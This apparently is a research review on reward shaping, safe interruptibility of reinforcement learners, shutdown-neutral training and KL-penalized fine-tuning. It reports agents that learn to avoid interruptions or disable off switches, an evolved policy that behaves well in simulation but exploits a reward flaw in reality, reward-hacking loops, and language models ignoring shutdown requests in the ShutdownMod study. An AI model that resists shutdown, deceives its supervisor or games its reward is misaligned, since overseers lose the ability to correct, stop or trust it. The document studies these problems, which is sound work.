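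Early in training, shaped agents died more often than unshaped ones. With the 7×7 view, the share of training episodes that ended in lava over the first 500,000 steps was 0.225 without shaping, 0.289 with the shortest-path potential and 0.533 with the straight-line potential. With the 5×5 view, the shares were 0.187, 0.430 and 0.582. These comparisons were exploratory, because the registered tests concerned learning, not deaths. The gap between the straight-line potential and no shaping at 5×5 has a 95 per cent interval of 0.30 to 0.48, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 0.06 between the shortest-path potential and no shaping at 7×7 is too small to rely on.

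The size of the bonus cannot be the whole explanation. The fatal step's advantage over the best forward step is larger under the shortest-path potential than under the straight-line potential, yet agents trained with the shortest-path potential died less often. This is probably because the straight-line potential leads agents up to the lava and along it, where a random wrong step is fatal, while the shortest-path potential leads them through the opening. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test this explanation.

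They also tested adding a warning to the straight-line potential by lowering it by 0.118 on every cell next to lava. The early death rate was 0.563, slightly higher than without the warning, and the agents learned no faster. Such a warning is weak because the shaping rewards telescope. The agent loses about 0.118 on entering a marked cell and regains it on leaving. A step into lava counts as leaving, so the fatal step earns 0.118 more than it would without the warning. The warning also covers the only way through, because the opening lies in the same line as the lava.

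A potential must be zero at both the lava and the goal, so it cannot distinguish them. If the designer makes all the other potentials positive, the shaping penalizes a step into lava, but it also penalizes the step into the goal. Müller and Kudenko had the same problem with their shifted potentials. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a shift only on the task without lava, so its effect on deaths is still unknown.

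### What the agents learned

The registered comparisons used the average success rate over training, which is higher for both faster learning and a better final policy. The table gives the results for LavaCrossing, with ten runs in each row. A run counts as never having learned if its final success rate was below 0.1.

| View | Potential | Average success in training | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early death rate |
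|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | none | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.225 |
| 7×7 | straight-line | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.533 |
| 7×7 | shortest-path | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.289 |
| 5×5 | none | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.187 |
| 5×5 | straight-line | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.582 |
| 5×5 | shortest-path | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.430 |

The shortest-path potential beat the straight-line potential with both views (p = 0.014 and 0.010 after correction for multiple comparisons). It also beat no shaping, narrowly at 7×7 (p = 0.0499) and more clearly at 5×5 (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning. At 5×5, the shortest-path potential helped learning most, but it also more than doubled the early death rate. Those deaths are harmless in a simulator, but similar failures could damage a robot that trains in the real world.

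The shortest-path potential seems to have helped by guiding agents to the opening, which the unshaped agents had not learned to find even though they had learned to avoid the lava. In the first 50,000 steps, 61 per cent of the unshaped agents' episodes at 7×7 ended in lava, but by the end of training the figure was under 2 per cent. Most of their remaining failures were episodes that ran out of time, and in 88 per cent of those the agent had not crossed the lava line.

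The software computes the shaping bonus from the full map, which the agent never sees, so the bonus supplies knowledge as well as guidance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not separate these two effects. They expected that shaping might help more when the agent sees less, and registered a test of this using the number of steps between crossing the barrier and reaching the goal. They found no detectable difference between the two views.

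Shaping could add little on SimpleCrossing, because the unshaped agents already averaged 0.89 with the 7×7 view and 0.94 with the 5×5 view. Neither potential changed the 7×7 average, but the straight-line potential lowered the 5×5 average to 0.82 (p = 0.002). A bonus that provably preserves the optimal policy therefore made these agents learn more slowly than no bonus.

### Agents that never stop looping

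On SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, seven of the ten runs shaped with the shortest-path potential ended with success rates between 0.94 and 1.00. In the other three, the agents never learned the task and moved in loops until time ran out in almost every training episode. None of the ten unshaped runs failed this way.

The small reward for standing still was the first suspected cause of the failures. When the potential is negative, each step without progress earns 0.01 times the remaining fraction of the path, and these rewards add up over 324 steps. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, while those that reached the goal collected about 2.1. With discounting, reaching the goal still gives the higher return, as the theorem requires.

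Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turns the reward for standing still into a penalty, and trained ten more agents, two of which never learned. The agents' most probable actions still led to a loop in 47 per cent of evaluation episodes, compared with 41 per cent before the shift, and average success in training remained well below that of agents trained without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar conclude that the per-step reward alone does not explain the loops.

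That seems right, but the shift also had a side effect that makes the test harder to interpret. The shortest path from the start is 12 moves long, so the shifted potential one move from the goal is 11/12, and the shaping term subtracts that amount on the last step. The task reward for a 20-step episode is 0.94, so the net reward on arrival is about 0.03. An agent that needs more than 30 steps gets a negative reward for reaching the goal. The shift doesn't change how strongly the discounted total favours the goal, because the agent has already received the difference along the way, but an agent with a poor critic may well learn to avoid the last step. At 500,000 steps, five of the ten shifted runs still had training success rates below 0.05, compared with three of the unshifted runs.

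The cause of the loops is still unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar name the critic as one possible cause, because it would have to learn V − Φ from a small patch of the grid. Two places at very different distances from the goal can look identical in a 5×5 view, so the critic has to give both the same estimate, and the discrepancy enters the errors that PPO learns from. If PPO used complete returns, this would only add noise, since shaping would then act like a baseline. But PPO sums these errors with decreasing weights, which makes it rely on the critic's predictions for later steps, so the critic's mistakes can also bias the updates.

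Theory on *asymmetric* methods, which give the critic information that the actor lacks, suggests a way to check this. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, bound the error of such a method after finitely many steps, for critics that are linear in their features, and show that giving the critic the full state removes the error terms that arise when different states look alike to the agent. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that the critic can receive any extra signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy gradient. One could therefore give the critic the shortest-path distance during training and see whether the loops disappear. No one has reported this experiment for the MiniGrid agents. The LavaCrossing results count somewhat against the explanation, because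 the same potential and 5×5 view produced no failed runs there.

A critic can also be too weak when nothing is hidden from it. In the trading game of *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, where shaping brought no reliable gain, the expected shaped reward for each action was a penalty on its squared distance from the best action, which is a very direct signal. The researchers tested the unshaped agents' critics in 120 states by comparing two actions, one on either side of the agent's preferred action. The critics ranked the pair correctly 51.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The actor network learned the right actions well from labelled examples, so it was not the obstacle.

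The other candidate is the scale of the rewards. The software in the MiniGrid experiments divides every reward by a running estimate of how widely returns vary, so a bonus that makes returns vary more shrinks the task reward the learner receives. The estimate also drifts during training, so potentials that should cancel exactly do so only approximately. PPO can be sensitive to reward scale. In the trading game, multiplying every reward by 100 lowered the payoff in all five runs, from an average of about −6 to −35.

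The MiniGrid results come from only two 9×9 grids and one PPO configuration, which Khabibullaev and Dandekar took from a public collection and used unchanged for every bonus. That configuration includes no reward for keeping the policy random, and a different choice might have stopped the agents from looping. Ten runs per condition are enough to show that such failures happen, but too few to estimate how common they are.

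### Bonuses without the guarantee

The same study also shows why the guarantee is useful. As a control, Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded the agent for every step that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal and did not penalize steps away from it. They trained ten agents with this bonus on each task, all with the 7×7 view, and none of the 20 learned to reach the goal. Their average success was 0.00, and their most probable actions led to loops in almost every episode.

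Like the circling bicycle, an agent can earn reward by repeating a loop. It can step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again in six actions, earning up to 0.118 each time. Repeated forever, this loop is worth about 2.0 after discounting, roughly as much as walking to the goal. The agents apparently found something better, since they collected 11.0 to 11.5 per timed-out episode, or about 0.034 per step, while the two-cell loop yields at most 0.020. Longer laps would explain the difference, because the agent spends fewer of its steps turning. These agents also had the lowest early death rate of any group on LavaCrossing, 0.077, so a low death rate by itself is poor evidence that an agent has learned its task.

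This control is an extreme case because it omits every penalty for moving away. In practice the cancellation doesn't have to be exact. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, used PPO to teach a simulated humanoid robot to run. They added hints for an upright posture, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs, either as direct rewards or as potentials. The discounted form of shaping made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the bonus but kept it at 0.99 in the return. This breaks strict invariance, but only slightly. The bonus Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the exact shaping reward plus 0.01 × Φ(s′), so the robot still gets a direct reward for each hint, at a hundredth of the potential's weight. The tuned direct rewards were 100 to 500 times stronger than this leftover reward.

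In ten runs of each kind, the potential form sped up training only marginally. Its main advantage was robustness. The variance in final performance between runs was 0.946, against 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with no hints. When Jeon and colleagues varied the hints' weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values, the direct rewards could dominate and spoil the robot's running, while results with the potential versions changed far less. The direct reward also held the body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height in the hint, whereas robots with the potential version ran at 0.639 metres.

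Even so, the potentials affected which gait the robots learned. Without shaping, the robots ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns. Both forms of shaping corrected this. Because the trained policy was not the optimum, a bonus that hardly changes the objective could still steer training away from a poor gait.

A more recent test used much worse hints. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, asked a small vision-language model which of two camera images showed a simulated robot arm closer to finishing its task, and trained a potential on the answers. The arm learned with soft actor-critic, another actor-critic method. On four of the seven tasks, the vision-language model chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time, whatever order the images were in, and on the button-pressing task it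 was right 59 per cent of the time. The arm still learned faster on that task with the resulting potential than with a reward that experts had designed by hand. When the same kind of learned score was added directly to the task reward, without the potential form, training settled on worse policies in three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with an artificial labeller of known accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level to open a door. With every label reversed, the agents were slower at first but still learned the true task and eventually did better than agents without shaping, perhaps because even a misleading bonus made them explore more. This strongly supports the claim that a bad potential does not leave the agent with a bad goal. However, all the episodes ran for a fixed number of steps, so an agent could not benefit from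 its remaining potential by ending one early. No one has tested how many more deaths a reversed potential would cause in a task with lava.

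## Learners that are meant to ignore interruptions

Reward shaping changes an agent's rewards. Interrupting a robot mid-task leaves the reward function alone but changes the experience the robot learns from, which can also change its policy. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives nothing. The average reward for fetching a box drops to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator only wanted to keep it dry. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off switch instead.

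### Interruptions as forced actions

Orseau and Armstrong redefine an interruption as a signal from the operator that temporarily overrides the agent's choice of action, so that the agent appears to have chosen a different policy. The signal doesn't alter the environment. The designer specifies the situations in which an interruption can start, an interruption policy such as "stand still", and a probability θ. When the signal arrives, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ and its own policy otherwise. So θ describes how reliably the agent obeys the signal, not how often the operator sends it.

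A learner is *safely interruptible* if, for any choice of situations and any interruption policy, some schedule of θ that rises to 1 lets the value of the agent's own policy approach that of the best policy for the uninterrupted task. In the limit, the agent acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The definition does not restrict what the agent does at any earlier time.

Whether a learner ignores interruptions depends on a small detail of its update rule. Q-learning moves its estimates towards r + γ max Q(s′, ·). The closely related algorithm *Sarsa* instead uses r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. If an interruption forces that action, it changes the target Sarsa learns from but not the one Q-learning uses.

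Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in a task with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first. In the second state, a again earns 1, but an interruption forces b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If θ is at least 0.5, the agent loses at least half of its expected reward on the second step, so always choosing a is worth less than 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75, a figure that ignores later interruptions. Always choosing b in the first state is worth more, 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and keeps the agent out of the state where the operator can interrupt it.

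Sarsa values a at less than 1.75 and b at 1.8, so it learns to choose b. Q-learning still values a at 2 and values b at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it learns to choose a. Sarsa fails the definition of safe interruptibility because it learns the policy that earns more while the interruptions continue. A variant called Safe Sarsa fixes this by updating, after an interruption, with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action it was made to take. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible.

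### The price of the conditions

Besides Q-learning's usual conditions for convergence, the theorem assumes bounded rewards and a finite environment where the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often while its policy becomes greedy and θ rises to 1. These last requirements are in tension because an agent that always obeys the button never explores situations where the operator always presses it.

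Orseau and Armstrong reconcile them by changing the exploration rate and the obedience probability slowly. One of their schedules sets the exploration rate to ε = 1/log t and the obedience probability to θ = 1 − 1/log t, up to constants. With both constants set to 1, after a million steps log t is 13.8, so the agent still takes a random action 7 per cent of the time and ignores the button on 7 per cent of the steps on which the operator presses it. Both rates fall to 1 per cent only after e¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 3 × 10⁴³. Smaller constants lower both rates but slow down learning. After a million steps, in a state where the operator always presses the button, the agent makes an uninterrupted exploratory move on about one step in 190. Dividing both constants by ten reduces that to one in 19,000.

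Their other schedule uses the number of visits n to each state, with ε = 1/√n and θ = 1 − 1/√n. After a million visits, both failure rates, ε and 1 − θ, have fallen to 0.1 per cent, much lower than under the first schedule. But the chance of an uninterrupted exploratory move on visit n is 1/n, so the agent makes only about 14 such moves on average over the million visits, or three or four random tries of each action if there are four actions.

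These figures are for the worst case. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may be enough in practice. If training can finish before anyone needs the button, it is easier to train without interruptions and then add the override to the finished policy. The theorem matters for agents that keep learning while people supervise them, but it does not limit how often a partly trained agent avoids the button. Such a limit would require a finite-time guarantee.

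### Tests with approximate learners

An early practical test shows how easily one can miss the conditions. In *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Möhn trained both algorithms, using linear function approximation, to balance a pole on a moving cart, and interrupted them whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units right of centre. Möhn first reported that interruptions made Q-learning spend two to three times as many steps on the left, and Sarsa four to six times as many. In other runs the effect changed direction, and Möhn withdrew the conclusion.

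The revised report, *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, uses ten times as much data. Each learner started from scratch at least 156 times and trained each time for 200 episodes of up to 500 steps. Under Q-learning, the cart's average position was −0.160 with interruptions and −0.074 without them. For Sarsa, the averages were −0.116 and −0.056. The positions had a standard deviation of 0.37 to 0.49, and Möhn gives no confidence intervals for the averages. He says the experiments raised more questions than they answered.

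Q-learning's shift was the larger of the two, so these results don't suggest that it was less affected. They don't contradict the theorem either, because the test didn't meet its conditions. The interruption ended the episode instead of replacing the agent's action, so both algorithms could have treated the lost reward as part of the task. Exploration stayed at 10 per cent, there was no schedule for θ, and the cart's position is continuous. At most, the test suggests that choosing Q-learning for its proven indifference achieves little if the rest of the set-up doesn't meet the proof's conditions.

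The interruption in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is closer to the theorem's. The agent loses 1 point per step, earns 50 at the goal and has at most 100 steps. The direct route passes through a cell where, in half of the episodes, an interruption holds the agent until time runs out. A button disables the interruption, but reaching it requires a detour. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42 if uninterrupted, while the route via the button takes 12 steps and returns 38. An interrupted episode returns about −100, so the direct route averages about (42 − 100)/2 = −29, and an agent that maximises reward presses the button.

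Leike and colleagues trained two neural agents for a million steps each. A2C, an actor-critic method like PPO, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of the deep Q-network, ignored the interruptions. Rainbow's result is encouraging because it used a neural network, while the theorem covers only tabular learners. Half of the episodes ran without interruption, which probably helped by giving the agent plenty of ordinary experience.

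But Rainbow's success depended on two choices in the code. During an interruption, the environment replaced the agent's chosen move, left, with up. Leike and colleagues had to change their software so that Rainbow learned from the move it actually made, up. Otherwise it would have learned that moving left in that cell often fails, and treated the interruption as a feature of the environment. They also stopped Rainbow from adding up rewards over several steps before each update, as it usually does, because those steps can include forced actions. In a related task, an agent with three-step updates quickly learned to take such actions into account. Each result leaves out the worst quarter of 20 runs, which reduces noise but could hide the failures that matter most for a safety claim.

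A good score on this task doesn't always mean that the agent is indifferent to interruptions. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the task without explaining the rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden safety measure, close to the maximum. In its written reasoning, the model mistook the interruption cell, marked I, for an item to collect. It walked straight into the cell and, when the interruption stopped it, concluded that it must have picked up the item.

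### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Leike and colleagues explained their results by the difference between off-policy learners such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy learners such as Sarsa and A2C. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this difference does not determine which learners ignore interruptions. It defines a *modified-action Markov decision process* as an MDP with an extra function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent actually performs action a in state s when its policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it covers interruptions, worn-out motors, and supervisors who inspect the agent's plans before letting it act.

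In an ordinary MDP, maximising total reward and solving the equations behind Q-learning or Sarsa all lead to an optimal policy. When actions are modified, they can lead to different policies. A method that searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward takes the modifications fully into account. The equation for Q-learning doesn't contain P_A, so its solution is the best policy for the unmodified task. Sarsa's solution depends on which next action is used in the update. Virtual Sarsa draws that action from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and ignores modifications even though it is on-policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent performed, so it accounts for modifications on later steps but not on the current one.

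Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be optimal without the modification if every action keeps occurring in every state. They add that ε-greedy exploration no longer guarantees this condition, since the modification may block exploratory actions. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and they construct a task where none exists.

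In their main experiment, a supervisor tests the agent in simulation. The agent chooses between simulation and reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 per cent of the time. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real task, the supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the policy would exploit the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. The table also covers two gridworld tasks, one with the off switch and one with a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward but makes most later moves random. The average rewards follow from the rules of the simulation task.

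| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 | yes | no |

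Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those that earn more, found the deceptive policy, which behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. An honest agent would average 1.8. All 100 runs of each algorithm ended in the policies shown. The agents that ignore oversight earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best of the four, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

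The whisky column shows that an agent that ignores every change to its actions also ignores damage it does to itself. A designer can get both tasks right by recording the drunken stumbling as part of the environment and the interruption as a modified action, but this requires deciding in advance how to classify each change.

Virtual Sarsa was also less stable than the table suggests. After it had learned to leave the off switch alone, its average probability of disabling the switch rose again towards the end of 100 million steps. Individual runs alternated between the two strategies, so even in a small gridworld, training could have stopped on either one. Langlois and Everitt attribute this instability to a fixed learning rate, which violates a condition of their theorem.

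### Several learners at once

Interruptions can also affect agents that nobody interrupts. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, which slows both cars down. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, and Adam can no longer safely use his brake even though it still works.

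With several learners, there is often no guarantee that their policies converge to anything optimal, so a definition based on the optimum is of little use. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that, given the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action taken, the probability of every possible update does not depend on θ. They also require the agents to keep exploring. This definition comes closer to preserving the learning process than Orseau and Armstrong's does, but it constrains only individual updates, so interruptions can still change which states the agents visit and therefore which of several equilibria they reach.

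Q-learners meet this requirement if they see everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own. Suppose that two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if their choices match. The second agent currently favours 1, and interruptions also make it choose 1. If the first agent chooses 0, it gets the reward only when the second is not interrupted and picks 0 while exploring. This has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is the exploration rate and θ is the probability of interruption. With ε = 0.1, the probability is 5 per cent without interruptions and 0.5 per cent at θ = 0.9. Because the first agent sees only its own choice and the reward, interruptions change the value it learns for choosing 0.

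The solution is to tell every agent when any agent has been interrupted and to discard those steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works when interruptions don't depend on the outcome of the current action. Discarding steps because of where they led would bias the data, for example by making a state look unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into.

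### Training an agent not to mind when it stops

In all these schemes, designers build the override into the agent and hope that learning doesn't undermine it. A newer approach, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed, is to train agents that have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes recent work on it by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues. Their agents collect coins in a gridworld and can press a button that delays shutdown. The training has two aims:

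- *Neutrality* is the entropy of the run length, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). It is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length. With two lengths, the maximum is 1.
- *Usefulness* compares the coins the agent collects in runs of each length with the most it could have collected in that time, and averages these ratios over the lengths it chooses.

Their reward function, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories), pays less when the agent repeats a length it has already used. A simplified version shows what this does to the optimal policy. Suppose that an agent plays two episodes, can choose a short or a long run in each, and doesn't remember the first episode during the second. Each episode pays the share of the available coins that it collects, and the second payment shrinks by a tenth if the length is the same as before. An agent that collects every coin and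 chooses the long run with probability p expects a total of

2 − 0.1 × [p² + (1 − p)²] = 1.9 + 0.2p(1 − p).

This is highest at p = ½, and failing to collect coins can only lower it. The optimal policy is therefore fully neutral and fully useful. An ordinary coin reward would not make such a policy optimal if the long run offered more coins.

The same formula shows that an agent can earn close to the maximum reward without being close to neutral. An agent that chooses the long run nine times in ten has an expected reward of 1.918, which is 98 per cent of the maximum of 1.95, but its neutrality is only 0.47 out of 1. A longer series of episodes or a larger penalty would increase the difference in reward, but researchers still have to measure neutrality directly, as Cullen and colleagues did. According to Thorstad, their trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures in gridworlds.

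Thorstad objects that even an optimally trained agent would lose some usefulness. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. A neutral agent chooses the short run half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. It still counts as fully useful because the measure compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The loss is hard to avoid because the training is meant to remove the preference for longer runs that would win those coins. Thorstad doubts that the case for expecting catastrophic shutdown resistance is strong enough to justify this loss.

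*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026, with Thornley among the co-authors) measures how much current agents resist shutdown without such training. It inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven language models a tool for checking whether a request was genuine. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in sessions with real developers. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Orseau and Armstrong solved a different problem, because their interruption replaces the agent's action, whereas a language model that reads a request has to decide to stop.

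When Anthropic's Fable 5 did not have the checking tool, it ignored 23 per cent of the requests in the command-line tasks, compared with none when it could check them. Models that stop readily may also obey fake requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 stopped in one. The study did not include agents trained for neutrality, so it is still unknown whether that training would lower these failure rates.

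## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Designers use reward shaping and safe interruptibility to preserve the best policy for the original task. When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, they often change the best policy on purpose. They penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, the *reference policy*, because the reward only approximates what they want and is least reliable on unfamiliar responses. For a single prompt, the objective is

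J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward for response y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The theory gives an exact formula for the best policy under this objective, and another for how far any other policy falls short of it.

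### The optimum and the gap

The policy that maximises J is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z, and substitute this into J. The terms with π_ref cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the only optimum, and

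J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity and the one condition it needs, that Z is finite. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the reference policy in the formula as a prior belief about good responses and the reward as evidence that updates it.

The optimal policy is unique, so it is clear which policy the training is meant to produce. This policy gives no probability to a response that the reference policy could never produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too, so it cannot collapse onto a single response.

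In practice these features restrict the policy less than they seem to. A language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so staying within its support rules out very little. A response can also keep a non-zero probability and still become very rare. With β = 0.01, if the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.05, the optimum gives the better one e⁵ ≈ 148 times as often. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the optimum tends to concentrate on a small part of what the reference policy can do. Full support also means that bad responses never disappear completely. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when the reward marks answers as right or wrong, the optimum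 still gives some wrong answers.

### What a small gap leaves open

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response to a prompt one time in a hundred, the reward for that response is 0.092 below the reward for every other response, and β = 0.01. The factor exp(−0.092/0.01) is about 1/10,000, so the optimal policy gives the harmful response about one time in a million.

Now take a policy that gives it once in a hundred times and otherwise matches the optimum. Its divergence from the optimum is

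0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082,

and multiplying by β gives a gap of about 0.0008. In this example that policy is the reference policy itself, so a model that has learned nothing is already within a thousandth of the optimum. Nobody would notice such a gap on a training curve. If a model passes a pass-or-fail check about half the time, estimating its average reward with a standard error of half the gap takes about 1.5 million responses.

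A harsher reward helps only a little. If the harmful response scored a full point below the others, the optimum would practically never give it, but a policy that gave it once in a hundred times would still lose only 0.01. A weaker penalty shrinks the gap in the objective between policies at the two original frequencies. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001. With that β, a policy at one in a hundred scores only 0.00008 below an optimum at one in a million.

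The identity sets only a loose upper limit on harm. With β = 0.01, a policy within 0.001 of this optimum can give the harmful response at most about 1.2 per cent of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would require knowing that the gap is below 0.00000014. The value of the optimum is also hard to compute, because Z is a sum over every possible response.

Real training also averages J over many prompts, which makes rare failures even harder to detect. If a policy always gives the harmful response on one training prompt in a thousand and matches the optimum on all the others, its average gap is only 0.00014. The average also doesn't measure how the policy behaves on prompts outside the training set.

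This all assumes that the network can represent π*. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) makes the same assumption to bound the gap for models trained on preference data, and notes that it may hold only approximately for large language models. The paper also uses a simpler lower bound on the gap, β times the squared Hellinger distance, which is another measure of how much two distributions differ. In the example above, this bound shows only that the loss is at least 0.0001.

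### Which penalty the code applies

Computing the KL divergence exactly would also require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so training software estimates it from samples. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects and papers do this in a way that doesn't optimise J.

The plain estimate of the divergence from a sampled response y is ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. A popular alternative adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1, which is zero on average and usually makes the estimate less noisy. Both give the correct divergence on average, but training depends on the gradient. The policy affects the divergence by determining both which responses are sampled and the ratio for each one. If the estimate is put into the loss and differentiated automatically, the software treats the samples as fixed and leaves out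 the policy's effect on which responses are sampled.

For the plain estimate, the average gradient is then Σ π(y) ∇ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The penalty in the code therefore adds noise to the gradient without changing its average.

For the less noisy estimate, the average gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two policies swapped. Most researchers call this the *forward* KL divergence and the intended one the *reverse* KL divergence, though Tang and Munos use the names the other way round. A reward with a forward penalty has a different optimum,

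π_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives the optimum under a forward penalty, and shows that the penalty amounts to training the model to imitate the reference policy's responses.

The swap matters a great deal for rare harm, because a response's probability falls exponentially with its reward under π*, but only in inverse proportion to λ − r(y) under π_fwd. With the same reward and β as in the earlier example, π_fwd gives the harmful response about once in 1,000 responses, compared with once in a million for π*. If the harmful response's reward were one point lower than that of the other responses, π_fwd would still give it once in 10,000.

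Tang and Munos tested where each version ends up on bandits with 100 arms, using four samples per update and repeating each experiment 100 times. With a correct gradient, the policy moved towards π* and settled closer to it when they used more samples. With either faulty version, it got no closer to π* than it started. The less noisy estimate led the policy to π_fwd instead, and more samples only brought it closer to π_fwd. Among the estimates that programmers put into the loss, half the square of the log ratio is an exception. Differentiating it gives the correct gradient, even though it is wrong on average as an estimate of the divergence.

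The other option is to subtract the estimate from the reward, as early RLHF systems did. The learner then treats the estimate as a fixed number and makes responses with a high estimate less likely. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared both estimates in both places by training two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. The third column of the table describes the average effect when the model makes a single choice.

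| Estimate | Added to | Average effect of the penalty | Training of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | reward | lowers the reverse KL, as intended | stable, best results |
| plain | loss | none | often unstable |
| less noisy | loss | lowers the forward KL | stable, weaker results |
| less noisy | reward | lowers the reverse KL but raises the forward KL | partial or complete collapse |

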